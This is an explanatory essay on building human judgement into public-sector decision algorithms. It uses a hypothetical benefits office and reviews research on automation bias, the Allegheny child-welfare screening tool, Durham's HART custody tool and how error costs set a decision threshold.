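# Designing Human Judgement into Public Decision Algorithms from the Start

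## Public decisions, discretion and the three points where people can act

Public decision algorithms are computer programs that public bodies use to decide individual cases, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a visa, allocate a flat, release a defendant before trial or send an inspector to a restaurant. Some are statistical models that find patterns in past cases, others apply written rules, and a few are little more than a points table. The usual safeguard is an official who checks each output, commonly called a "human in the loop". While still setting up the program, an agency can also decide what people will contribute.

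A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that an official then makes. In an automated decision, software determines the outcome without an official. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers both, because it applies to any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated even if the software only gives the officer a summary or a score. The directive covers a program that estimates the probability of fraud, but not one that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation clearly sets that age limit, since such a program replaces nobody's judgement.

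The line between supporting a decision and automating it blurs in practice. Steen, Timan and van de Poel (2021), in *Responsible innovation, anticipation and responsiveness*, describe a continuum between the two, using the example of police officers who see a risk-assessment algorithm's red flags beside citizens' names. They ask whether officers who always followed the flags would be acting autonomously or as cogs in a machine, and what use the algorithm would be to officers who never followed them.

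### A benefits office with 1,000 claims

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an office receives 1,000 housing benefit claims in a month and must choose which to investigate before paying. One hundred of the claims are incorrect, through fraud or honest mistakes, and would lead to payments the claimants are not entitled to, but the office does not know which ones. It has staff for about 150 investigations a month. Each investigation delays payment by several weeks. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that an investigation always reveals whether the claim is correct.

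A risk score estimates how likely a stated outcome is in a given case. Here, an algorithm gives every claim a score from 0 to 100 percent for how likely the claim is to be incorrect. The threshold is the score at which the recommended action changes. With a threshold of 20 percent, the system recommends investigating every claim that scores 20 percent or more and paying the rest.

An override is an official's decision to depart from the recommendation, in either direction. A caseworker may pay a claim that scores 35 percent because a letter from the employer explains the odd income figure, or investigate one that scores 4 percent because two unrelated claimants have handed in the same lease.

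The office can make two errors. It can investigate a correct claim, so that someone who is entitled to the money waits for it (a false positive, in the language of statistics). Or it can pay an incorrect claim without looking (a false negative). If officials follow every recommendation, the threshold alone settles how many of each occur:

| Threshold | Claims investigated | Incorrect claims caught | Correct claims delayed | Incorrect claims paid |
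|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 80 | 220 | 20 |
| 20% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| 40% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 |

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 percent would catch 20 more incorrect claims. It would also delay 130 more people whose claims are correct and double the investigators' work. The office cannot determine from data on past claims, however much it has, whether catching those 20 claims justifies the added delays and work.

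Britain has a real counterpart. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, a large means-tested benefit, and says that staff will make all decisions. Four weeks earlier, the department said in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, because a model can select claims for review and leave staff to decide what happens next. Selection still affects claimants who have to produce documents and wait.

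### Setting, case and review

People can act on such a system at three points. The first is the setting stage, before the system is used, when the agency chooses goals, data, error costs, the division of work and what officials will see on their screens. In the benefits office, someone decides at this stage that the algorithm will predict incorrect claims rather than, say, only large overpayments. Someone also picks the 20 percent threshold, and might rule that claims from people without tax records go straight to a caseworker. Each of these choices affects all 1,000 claims, and next month's as well, but the people who make them never meet a claimant.

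At the case stage, an official decides an individual claim with the system's help. The official can ask for another document, correct a wrong entry, consider facts missing from the data and choose the outcome for that person, but cannot change the threshold.

The review stage covers any check of a recommendation or decision after the system produces it. A caseworker may have to confirm each recommendation, a supervisor may sample finished files, and a tribunal may hear an appeal. Reviewers can reverse a result, but a late reversal does not undo the weeks a family spent without the money, and an appeal helps only the people who make one.

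The case and review points can occur at the same desk within the same minute, but they involve different tasks. A caseworker who works through the claim and treats the score as one fact among several is deciding a case. A caseworker who receives a finished recommendation and has to approve or reject it is reviewing, even if the job title and screen are the same.

Agencies do not always follow this sequence in order. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, divide the life of a public algorithm into similar stages but warn that these are an analytic tool, because real development returns to earlier stages. A run of successful appeals, for example, may lead the benefits office to reconsider its threshold. But the rule stands until someone reopens the design. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) calls encoded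 discretion "asymmetric" because an agency can soften a system-level rule only by redesigning the system, whereas a caseworker with room for judgement can show leniency in an individual case.

### Discretion before the first case

Discretion is legally permitted room to choose between outcomes in a case, not freedom to do as one likes. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, a study of Canadian public law, McCann (2023) treats it as reasoned decision-making based on the factors that the legislature and the context make relevant. In his examples from Vancouver's dog rules, a licence follows automatically once the owner has supplied the information and paid the fee, so no judgement is lost if software issues it. But a person has to judge whether a dog has a known propensity to attack without provocation, and must therefore wear a muzzle.

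McCann argues that discretion lies with the people who decide to use an algorithm, select it, design it, shape its input data and interpret its output, and never with the algorithm itself. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) give a technical reason that supports this view in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*. A trained model or a rule-based program applies criteria from earlier data or instructions, so any judgement it applies to a claimant is one that somebody made beforehand. It cannot revise those criteria when an unfamiliar case arises. Its developers can retrain it later, but that does not help with the case at hand.

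Most of the choices in McCann's list fall in the setting stage, and they can look like technical details. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Silicon Valley Triage Tool in Santa Clara County, California, which predicts which homeless people will become high-cost users of public services in the next year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. Although high cost may be a fair sign of high need, the tool could give a low rank to a young person who costs little now but may suffer more over the long run. Unless someone has already decided who should come first, the model's builders make housing policy when they choose the outcome to predict.

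### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that public policy is in important ways the sum of what caseworkers, police officers and other "street-level bureaucrats" do in crowded offices and daily encounters. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) asked what happens to these officials' power to make policy when computers take over the encounters.

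Bovens and Zouridis take the Dutch system of student grants as their main case. Officials once knew many of the students and had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Automating one step forced the agency to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

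In a system-level bureaucracy, the clerks disappear too. Applicants enter their own data, and the remaining staff design and maintain systems, manage production, or answer questions and complaints. Dutch traffic fines changed similarly after 1990, when cameras and fixed penalties replaced an officer's impression of the driver. Under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce the fine of a driver who showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing.

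Bovens and Zouridis grant that the change had a good side, because an expert system will not look out of the window to see whether you came by car. But they worry that power has moved to designers and legal staff, who now choose the definitions and turn vague legal terms into decision trees, which in effect is drafting rules. In one case, an administrative court refused to accept how the designers and legal staff had translated the travel-expenses scheme into the student-finance algorithm. Bovens and Zouridis propose remedies including an advance review, which would show parliament what policy choices the digital version of a law involves, and hardship clauses for circumstances that the algorithm leaves out. The advance review puts people into the setting stage. A hardship clause also has to be written at that stage, but it takes effect later, when a claimant invokes it.

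They limit the thesis to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether it holds for teaching, nursing or policing. Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the shift had gone further. Computers made 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90 percent of some 11 million tax returns a year. Officials handled the rest but did not choose which cases they received. Preset fraud-risk rules selected the tax returns, while child-benefit claims went to a civil servant because of a fraud tag or because a foreign element left the data incomplete. Anyone who designs a human role into such a system therefore has to ask which cases will reach that person.

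Front-line staff keep some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite Dutch research from 2007 which concluded that operational staff still have room for interpretation and that the technology only hides it. Pääkkönen and colleagues also expect discretion to persist. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French industrial monopoly where rules governed nearly everything except machine breakdowns, which gave unusual power to the maintenance workers who could do the repairs. In a benefits office, the equivalent might be the clerk who decides whether a lodger counts as part of the household before the algorithm computes anything.

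### The strategic and the practical decision-maker

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two people whom the phrase "human in the loop" conflates. The strategic decision-maker introduces the system to reach a social goal, such as lower unemployment. The practical decision-maker oversees the system's recommendations and makes the final decision about each person.

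An employment service is one example. The algorithm uses a job-seeker's recorded features to predict an outcome, such as the chance of finding work within three months. It then uses the prediction to recommend a treatment, such as a place on a training course. A caseworker decides which treatment the person gets, and may use facts that are missing from the data. Those facts can improve the decision, but they can also introduce prejudice.

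The formal version makes the difficulty plain. The strategic decision-maker picks the algorithm A that maximises

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

where g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society (the change in women's unemployment, for example) and each weight w expresses how much that statistic matters. Society, however, experiences the treatments that caseworkers apply, which may differ from the ones the algorithm recommends. If caseworkers can override without limit, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which values the system realises. Even where they may change only a small fixed share of recommendations, Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a strategic decision-maker who leaves those changes out of account can end up with the wrong algorithm. A cautious one could choose the algorithm that does best under the most damaging overrides the rules permit.

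Problems also arise when caseworkers don't know why a director made a choice. Suppose the benefits office's director chose 20 percent because delays push tenants into arrears. A caseworker who doesn't know this may investigate dozens of low-scoring claims out of diligence and undo the trade-off the director intended.

Officials should not necessarily carry out the director's wishes, because an override that goes against those wishes may serve the public if the director chose badly. Tschiatschek and colleagues liken the relation to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party acts on behalf of another and their interests or information differ. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) applies the same idea one level up, treating the bodies that design or implement these systems as agents of the public, which cannot reliably observe the trade-offs those bodies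 make.

### What can an agency fix in advance?

A human role fixed at the setting stage can continue after it. The benefits office could have caseworkers help choose the threshold before launch. It could also require that certain claims go to a person without a score, or that caseworkers write down their own view of a claim before the recommendation appears. In the last two arrangements, people still judge individual claims, but the design determines which claims they judge, with what information and when. The familiar alternative is to build the algorithm first and then ask an official to check its output, which people may do well or badly.

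The question is which human roles an agency can fix in advance, within the legal limits on handing over discretion, and whether those roles work better than checking decisions afterwards. For the benefits office, "better" fairly clearly means delaying fewer correct claims and paying fewer incorrect ones, or openly choosing a trade-off between the two that it can defend to the people waiting.

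## What happens when an official checks each recommendation

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public sector algorithms. They consist of 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores that Green chose because they were controversial, so the collection is not representative. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore applies to the case and review stages and does not address what people can do at the setting stage.

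### What the policies ask of the official

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which, with some exceptions, gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions if the effects on them are legal or similarly serious. Twelve of these also let people ask for a human to review an automated decision.

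Fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion. The 2021 version of Canada's directive required a person to make the final decision wherever the likely impact was high or very high. Arnold Ventures, which developed a risk score that American judges use before trial, emphasises that judges do not have to follow it.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three conditions that recur across them. The official must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the score.

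Green concludes that people cannot reliably do any of this. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade, because a clerk who approves every file technically satisfies it. Giving officials real authority doesn't help much if they use it badly. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Several policies recommend explaining the algorithm's output, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, but does not remove it.

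Green traces part of the problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions in the first place.

### How a check can protect a bad tool

Green's second finding is that an ineffective check can do harm by making a doubtful algorithm look safe to adopt. His example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but let judges consult it when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning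 is self-defeating. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it isn't allowed to change any.

The check also gives the agency someone to blame. After a faulty facial recognition match, police in Detroit arrested an innocent man. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Austria's employment service has praised its job-seeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, but has answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" for the caseworker.

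These are individual cases, and Green does not measure how often an oversight clause has led an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. He also writes that if an algorithm ignores something that matters to the decision, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm, but this overlooks facts that come up in only one case, which nobody can add in advance. He proposes that agencies justify the algorithm and show that the check works before the public or an elected body approves it.

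Agencies still have officials check each recommendation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch city where caseworkers assess welfare eligibility with Avola, a program that applies written legal rules. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworkers have discretion over the final decision. The researchers worked with eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to identify what could still go wrong. Their list included wrongful denials that the claimant has no effective way to contest, a danger they could not have seen from the register alone.

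### Automation bias and selective adherence

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) used three survey experiments in the Netherlands to test for it in a public decision. They also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person it concerns.

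Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. Half were told that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half were told that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The researchers made the two sources conflict by never giving the worst written assessment to the teacher with the lowest score, a 4. A participant who dismissed that teacher was following the score despite the written assessments.

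In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the surname El Amrani, common among Dutch people of Moroccan background, for others. The comparison between the two names includes only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Followed the score, Dutch name | Followed the score, Moroccan-Dutch name |
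|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. Citizens treated the algorithm's advice and the consultants' advice alike, while civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm's. Most people in every group followed the written assessment.

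Selective adherence appeared among the citizens, though the evidence is thin. The gap between 8.6 and 12.3 percent is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. The gap also came mostly from participants who thought the advice was human. In that group, the share following the score rose from 6.2 to 12.9 percent when the name changed, compared with a rise from 10.6 to 11.6 percent in the algorithm group. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people apply stereotypes to advice, but little that algorithms strengthen this tendency.

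The effect of the name was reversed among civil servants, who answered only weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select high-risk applicants. Employees checked the flagged applications by hand, but the tax authority still wrongly accused families, many of them with dual nationality, of fraud. The data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants wary. They also acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought respectable, since a panel with links to the government had invited them.

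The results are less reassuring for a benefits office than they look. Participants saw the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, but a caseworker with a long queue might have to open another database to find it. Failing to look for such evidence is one of the main forms of automation bias. Each participant also saw the score only once, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more as they get used to a system that is usually right.

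### Is the pair better than the best of the two?

Even an official who doesn't defer blindly to the algorithm may add nothing. Researchers have run many experiments looking for complementarity, which is when official and algorithm together do better than either alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The paper reports differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI help did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does with "pay" or "investigate".

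If the law requires a person to decide, the benefits office should compare caseworkers with and without the score, and on average the score helps. If the office could lawfully let the algorithm decide alone, the same experiments suggest that adding a caseworker may reduce accuracy.

The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the experiments in the collection shows both patterns with the same screen design and an equally accurate AI:

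| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output in more than 95 percent of the systems. Someone who is good at the task may also be good at telling when to trust the AI, while someone who is bad at it overrules some of the AI's correct answers. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

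Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, likewise report that in the vast majority of quantitative studies, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone. They give two reasons why a person and an AI could do better together than either would alone. First, they may have different information. A radiologist, for example, can talk to the patient, while the model has only the scan. Second, people and models process the same information differently and so make different mistakes. In one of the paper's experiments, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and participants saw its estimate along with a photograph of the house. Participants and the AI together did better than either alone.

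It is unclear how far these results hold for newer models, because all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate the current generation. There are signs that the average was already changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the pooled studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall loss or gain. Later papers still rely on this meta-analysis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) repeats its result in a discussion of research work, and adds that people and models may err together because both rely on the same literature and data. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses earlier work arguing that nobody should assume a joint gain without naming its source, such as access to different information.

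If the split in the older experiments persists, checking will do less to improve accuracy as models get better, because the machine will outperform people on more tasks. An official who reads the same records as the algorithm would then have little to add. The experiments can't show how quickly this would apply to public agencies, whose risk scores sometimes come from simple statistical models. They also measured performance on tasks that could be scored, mostly outside real offices.

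### The call workers of Allegheny County

The best-documented case of officials catching an algorithm's mistakes comes from child protection. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 US states had considered using predictive tools in this field, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses administrative records to estimate how likely each child in a report is to be removed from home, and how likely the hotline is to receive another call about that child. The worker sees one number from 1 to 20, which is the highest score any child in the report receives on either estimate. A report with a removal score of 18 or more is labelled "mandatory screen-in",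 but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this glitch to study how workers had responded to the wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 reports in which the worker had a real choice.

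The workers did take the tool into account. They still investigated about 45 percent of reports, but their choices followed the scores more closely. They investigated 71 percent of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 percent before they had the tool.

They had not followed it blindly either. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose corrected score was higher and only about 30 percent of the rest. When social workers then visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports in that range, compared with 15 percent of the others. The comparison of opened cases matters because it doesn't assume that the tool's corrected score was right.

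The workers were better at noticing danger the score missed than at sparing families it wrongly marked as risky. Overestimated scores made no clear difference to what they did, except at the very top of the scale. Most of the errors were small, so the glitch is weaker evidence of how officials would cope with a badly broken system.

#### Racial gaps with and without the workers

A second group, led by Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton, studied how the same workers affected racial disparities. After they published, the county sent them better data and advised them to select cases differently. They reran all their analyses and reported the results in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

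In the new analysis, a policy of investigating every high-scoring child would have covered 67.9 percent of the Black children reported and 50.0 percent of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 percent of the Black children and 43.1 percent of the white children, a gap of 7.1 points. The original study's main finding therefore still held, that workers kept the gap much smaller than the tool alone would have made it.

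But the gap before the county introduced the tool was 7.8 points, close to the gap afterwards. The workers mostly prevented a new disparity and did little to reduce the old one. Similarly, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool's introduction did not significantly widen or narrow racial differences. The comparison also depends on a hypothetical policy that would have investigated more children than the workers did. A score can sometimes help correct workers' decisions, too. In a child-protection field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

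The new data reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone looked more accurate than the workers using it, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. In the second, the workers looked more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. They add that the workers were not trying to predict what the tool predicts, so its targets are not a fair test of the workers' decisions.

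#### What made the check work

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions to see which mattered. Based on their data and talks with county staff, they think several did. The workers heard the call itself and had the access and time to check the administrative records, which held the correct history even when the tool misread it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read raw records without a score. People hired later might not, and would need training in what the first group learned by doing the work.

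The tool also showed only a number, without an explanation or the inputs behind it. The evidence doesn't show whether seeing the inputs would have helped workers spot the zeros or led them to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

The county had set most of these conditions before any call came in. It let workers see the records and override the tool, and it required a supervisor's signature for one kind of override. In the benefits office, a caseworker who sees only the score and the form that produced it would have the same authority as an Allegheny call worker but much less information to judge the score by.

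### Removing the official instead

Some legal scholars draw the opposite lesson from the weakness of human checks. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese (2024) endorses a 2020 argument by Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago. Huq examined the reasons for giving people a right to a human decision and found none sufficient. He argues that people should have a right to a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it. If an algorithm is flawed, the state owes them a better one, and human review is likely to be a "reliably unreliable" substitute.

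Huq questions the usual reasons for preferring human decisions. Officials can be biased as well as algorithms, and engineers can at least in principle correct a bias in software. A defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as hard to understand as an algorithm, and officials make many decisions, including police stops, without giving reasons. A human decision may also be no more dignified, since a claimant might prefer a machine to a hurried stranger who judges them in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes them. Coglianese adds that many people like automated services, citing eBay's tool for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. That example doesn't apply easily to welfare, because benefit claimants, unlike shoppers, usually can't go elsewhere.

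Huq's argument is strongest where the official knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't. This was true in the hotel-review experiment, where human involvement only made the results worse. His argument also depends on the machine being more accurate, which he says is often true overall. That can be hard to establish. In the Allegheny data, changing which cases the researchers counted reversed the answer.

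The argument is weaker where officials have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. Even then, they have to make better choices than the algorithm would with a different threshold. In the invented benefits office, the algorithm flags 150 claims at a threshold of 20 percent, and 90 of those claims are correct. Suppose the office wants to pay 100 of the 150 without investigating. Choosing them at random would give 60 correct claims on average, while raising the threshold to 40 percent and paying the 100 claims no longer flagged would give 70. Caseworkers who choose the 100 themselves therefore have to pick more than 70 correct claims to justify their role.

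A letter from an employer could take them past 70. The office might also start recording such letters for the algorithm to use, which would make Huq's case for a better machine somewhat stronger again. But the office can't record everything in advance. Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a British government blog post by Thea Snow, describes an imaginary social worker who rings the mother of a child absent from school. The tool has rated the risk as low. On the phone the mother behaves in a way the social worker has seen only a few times in 20 years, and the social worker escalates the case. In another of Snow's examples, the same social worker overrides a low score because she heard that morning about a different child who had died. An agency that only counts overrides couldn't tell these two decisions apart.

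Huq concedes that machines may not be able to make fundamental choices between values. In Allegheny, even a perfect estimate of risk would not settle whether to send an investigator to a family that one had visited last month. The workers had to weigh the risk against the intrusion and the county's limited staff. Without them, someone would still have to make that choice, but beforehand and for every family at once, by setting a threshold or writing a rule about recent visits.

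Officials who check an algorithm's recommendations may stop weighing the considerations it leaves out. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other relevant considerations, and could do so without noticing. An agency that keeps officials mainly to weigh what the algorithm leaves out needs to check whether they still do so when they see the score.

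## Choosing the target, the inputs and the cost of each error

Call workers in Allegheny County weighed risk against intrusion one family at a time. An agency that wants to do part of this weighing in advance must choose the outcome its algorithm will predict, the records that stand in for that outcome and the facts the algorithm may use. It must then decide how serious each kind of error is, which sets the threshold. The people who make these choices may not see them as policy, or as their own. Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a Dutch dissertation on how public organisations design such systems, argues that public servants underestimate their influence as long as they do not see themselves as designers.

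### The outcome and the records that stand in for it

By law, the benefits office must decide whether a claimant meets the conditions for housing benefit. An algorithm cannot learn that directly, so it has to learn from something recorded in past files, such as an investigator's decision to reduce or stop a payment. These records are incomplete and sometimes wrong, because investigators make mistakes and leave no findings on claims they never opened. If staff used to investigate mostly self-employed claimants, the files will contain many incorrect claims from the self-employed and few from anyone else, whatever the true rates are. A reduced payment also doesn't show whether the claimant lied or misread the form, although the law treats those very differently.

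Police records have the same weakness. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, reviewed four tools with a group of academics and police staff. They point out that the data reflect what people report and whom prosecutors charge, so a tool's accuracy measures how well it predicts recorded outcomes. They think good tools can reduce the problem, particularly tools that predict violent crime. But acting on a forecast also changes later records. If officers often visit a high-risk person who then does not reoffend, the data will show a false alarm, even if the visits prevented a crime.

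Choosing a single outcome can also leave out other aims. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe research on American housing vouchers, which agencies allocate by priority category. The categories reflect a loose mix of values, including local ties, health needs and old ideas about who deserves help. Replacing the categories with one predicted outcome would make an agency's list more consistent, but it would drop any of those values that the outcome doesn't measure.

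### Predicting risk or predicting who benefits

Even a perfect risk score may be the wrong guide when an agency is deciding whom to help. Suppose an employment service has one place left on a training course. The course would cut Anna's chance of still being out of work in a year from 90 percent to 85 percent, and Ben's from 50 percent to 25 percent. Ranking by risk would give Anna the place, although the course would lower Ben's risk by 25 percentage points and hers by only 5.

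The service might still choose Anna because she is worse off, and that is a defensible policy. But it needs to know it is making this choice, which a list ranked by risk hides. Predicting benefit is also harder than predicting risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course. The service therefore needs an experiment or strong assumptions about who took the course in the past.

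Liu and colleagues argue that this gap helps to explain why accurate predictions often fail to improve people's lives. Wisconsin uses a system to predict which pupils will drop out of school, and an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The two programmes differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that the choice of target made the difference. Choosing the right target is also not enough, because staff may not use the tool. In an earlier trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each job-seeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

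For the benefits office, risk is close to the right target, because an investigation is useful mainly if the claim is incorrect. The same score would be a poor guide to which claimants need debt advice.

### Which facts may the algorithm use?

A fact can improve predictions and still be a bad input, perhaps because discrimination law rules it out or because it measures the agency's own past behaviour. Leaving out a characteristic such as race does not always help, since a model can often reconstruct it from the remaining facts.

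Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north-east of England, faced these questions with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The tool sorted people under arrest into three groups by what it predicted they would do in the next two years. High risk meant a serious offence such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, moderate risk meant only less serious offending, and low risk meant no offending. A custody officer could use the forecast when deciding whether to detain the suspect, prosecute them or divert them from court. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* says the tool was installed in mid-2016.

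HART used 34 inputs. Most concerned previous offending, according to Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, but two others were more contentious. One was the number of intelligence reports the police held on the suspect. In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, a master's thesis written with the force's support, Urwin (2016) found that suspects in the high-risk group averaged 71 such reports and those in the low-risk group fewer than two. The tool counted the reports whether or not they were true, so to some extent it measured how much attention the police had already given someone.

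The other contentious input was the suspect's postcode. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* quotes a warning that if officers concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they will arrest more people there, and those arrests will then become data for the next version of the model.

The force also limited HART to its own records, so the model could miss offences in a neighbouring area. Oswald and colleagues give this as one reason the tool could only support custody officers, who could look up national records.

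### From costs to a threshold

Once the algorithm produces a risk score, the agency needs to decide how high a score justifies action. Decision theory gives a simple answer if the agency can say how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is incorrect, *a* the cost of needlessly investigating a correct claim, and *b* the cost of paying an incorrect one. An investigation is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected costs are:

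Investigating: a(1 − p)

Paying: bp

The office should investigate when the first is smaller than the second:

a(1 − p) < bp

a < (a + b)p

p > a/(a + b)

The threshold is therefore a/(a + b). If a missed incorrect claim is four times as bad as a needless delay, then a = 1 and b = 4, and the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent, which is the figure the benefits office chose. If the delay is four times as bad as the missed claim, because tenants lose their homes while they wait, then a = 4 and b = 1, and the office should investigate only claims that are more than 80 percent likely to be incorrect.

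Applying both sets of costs to the office's 1,000 claims shows how much depends on them:

| Threshold | Correct claims delayed | Incorrect claims paid | Total errors | Total cost if a = 1, b = 4 | Total cost if a = 4, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 20 | 240 | 300 | 900 |
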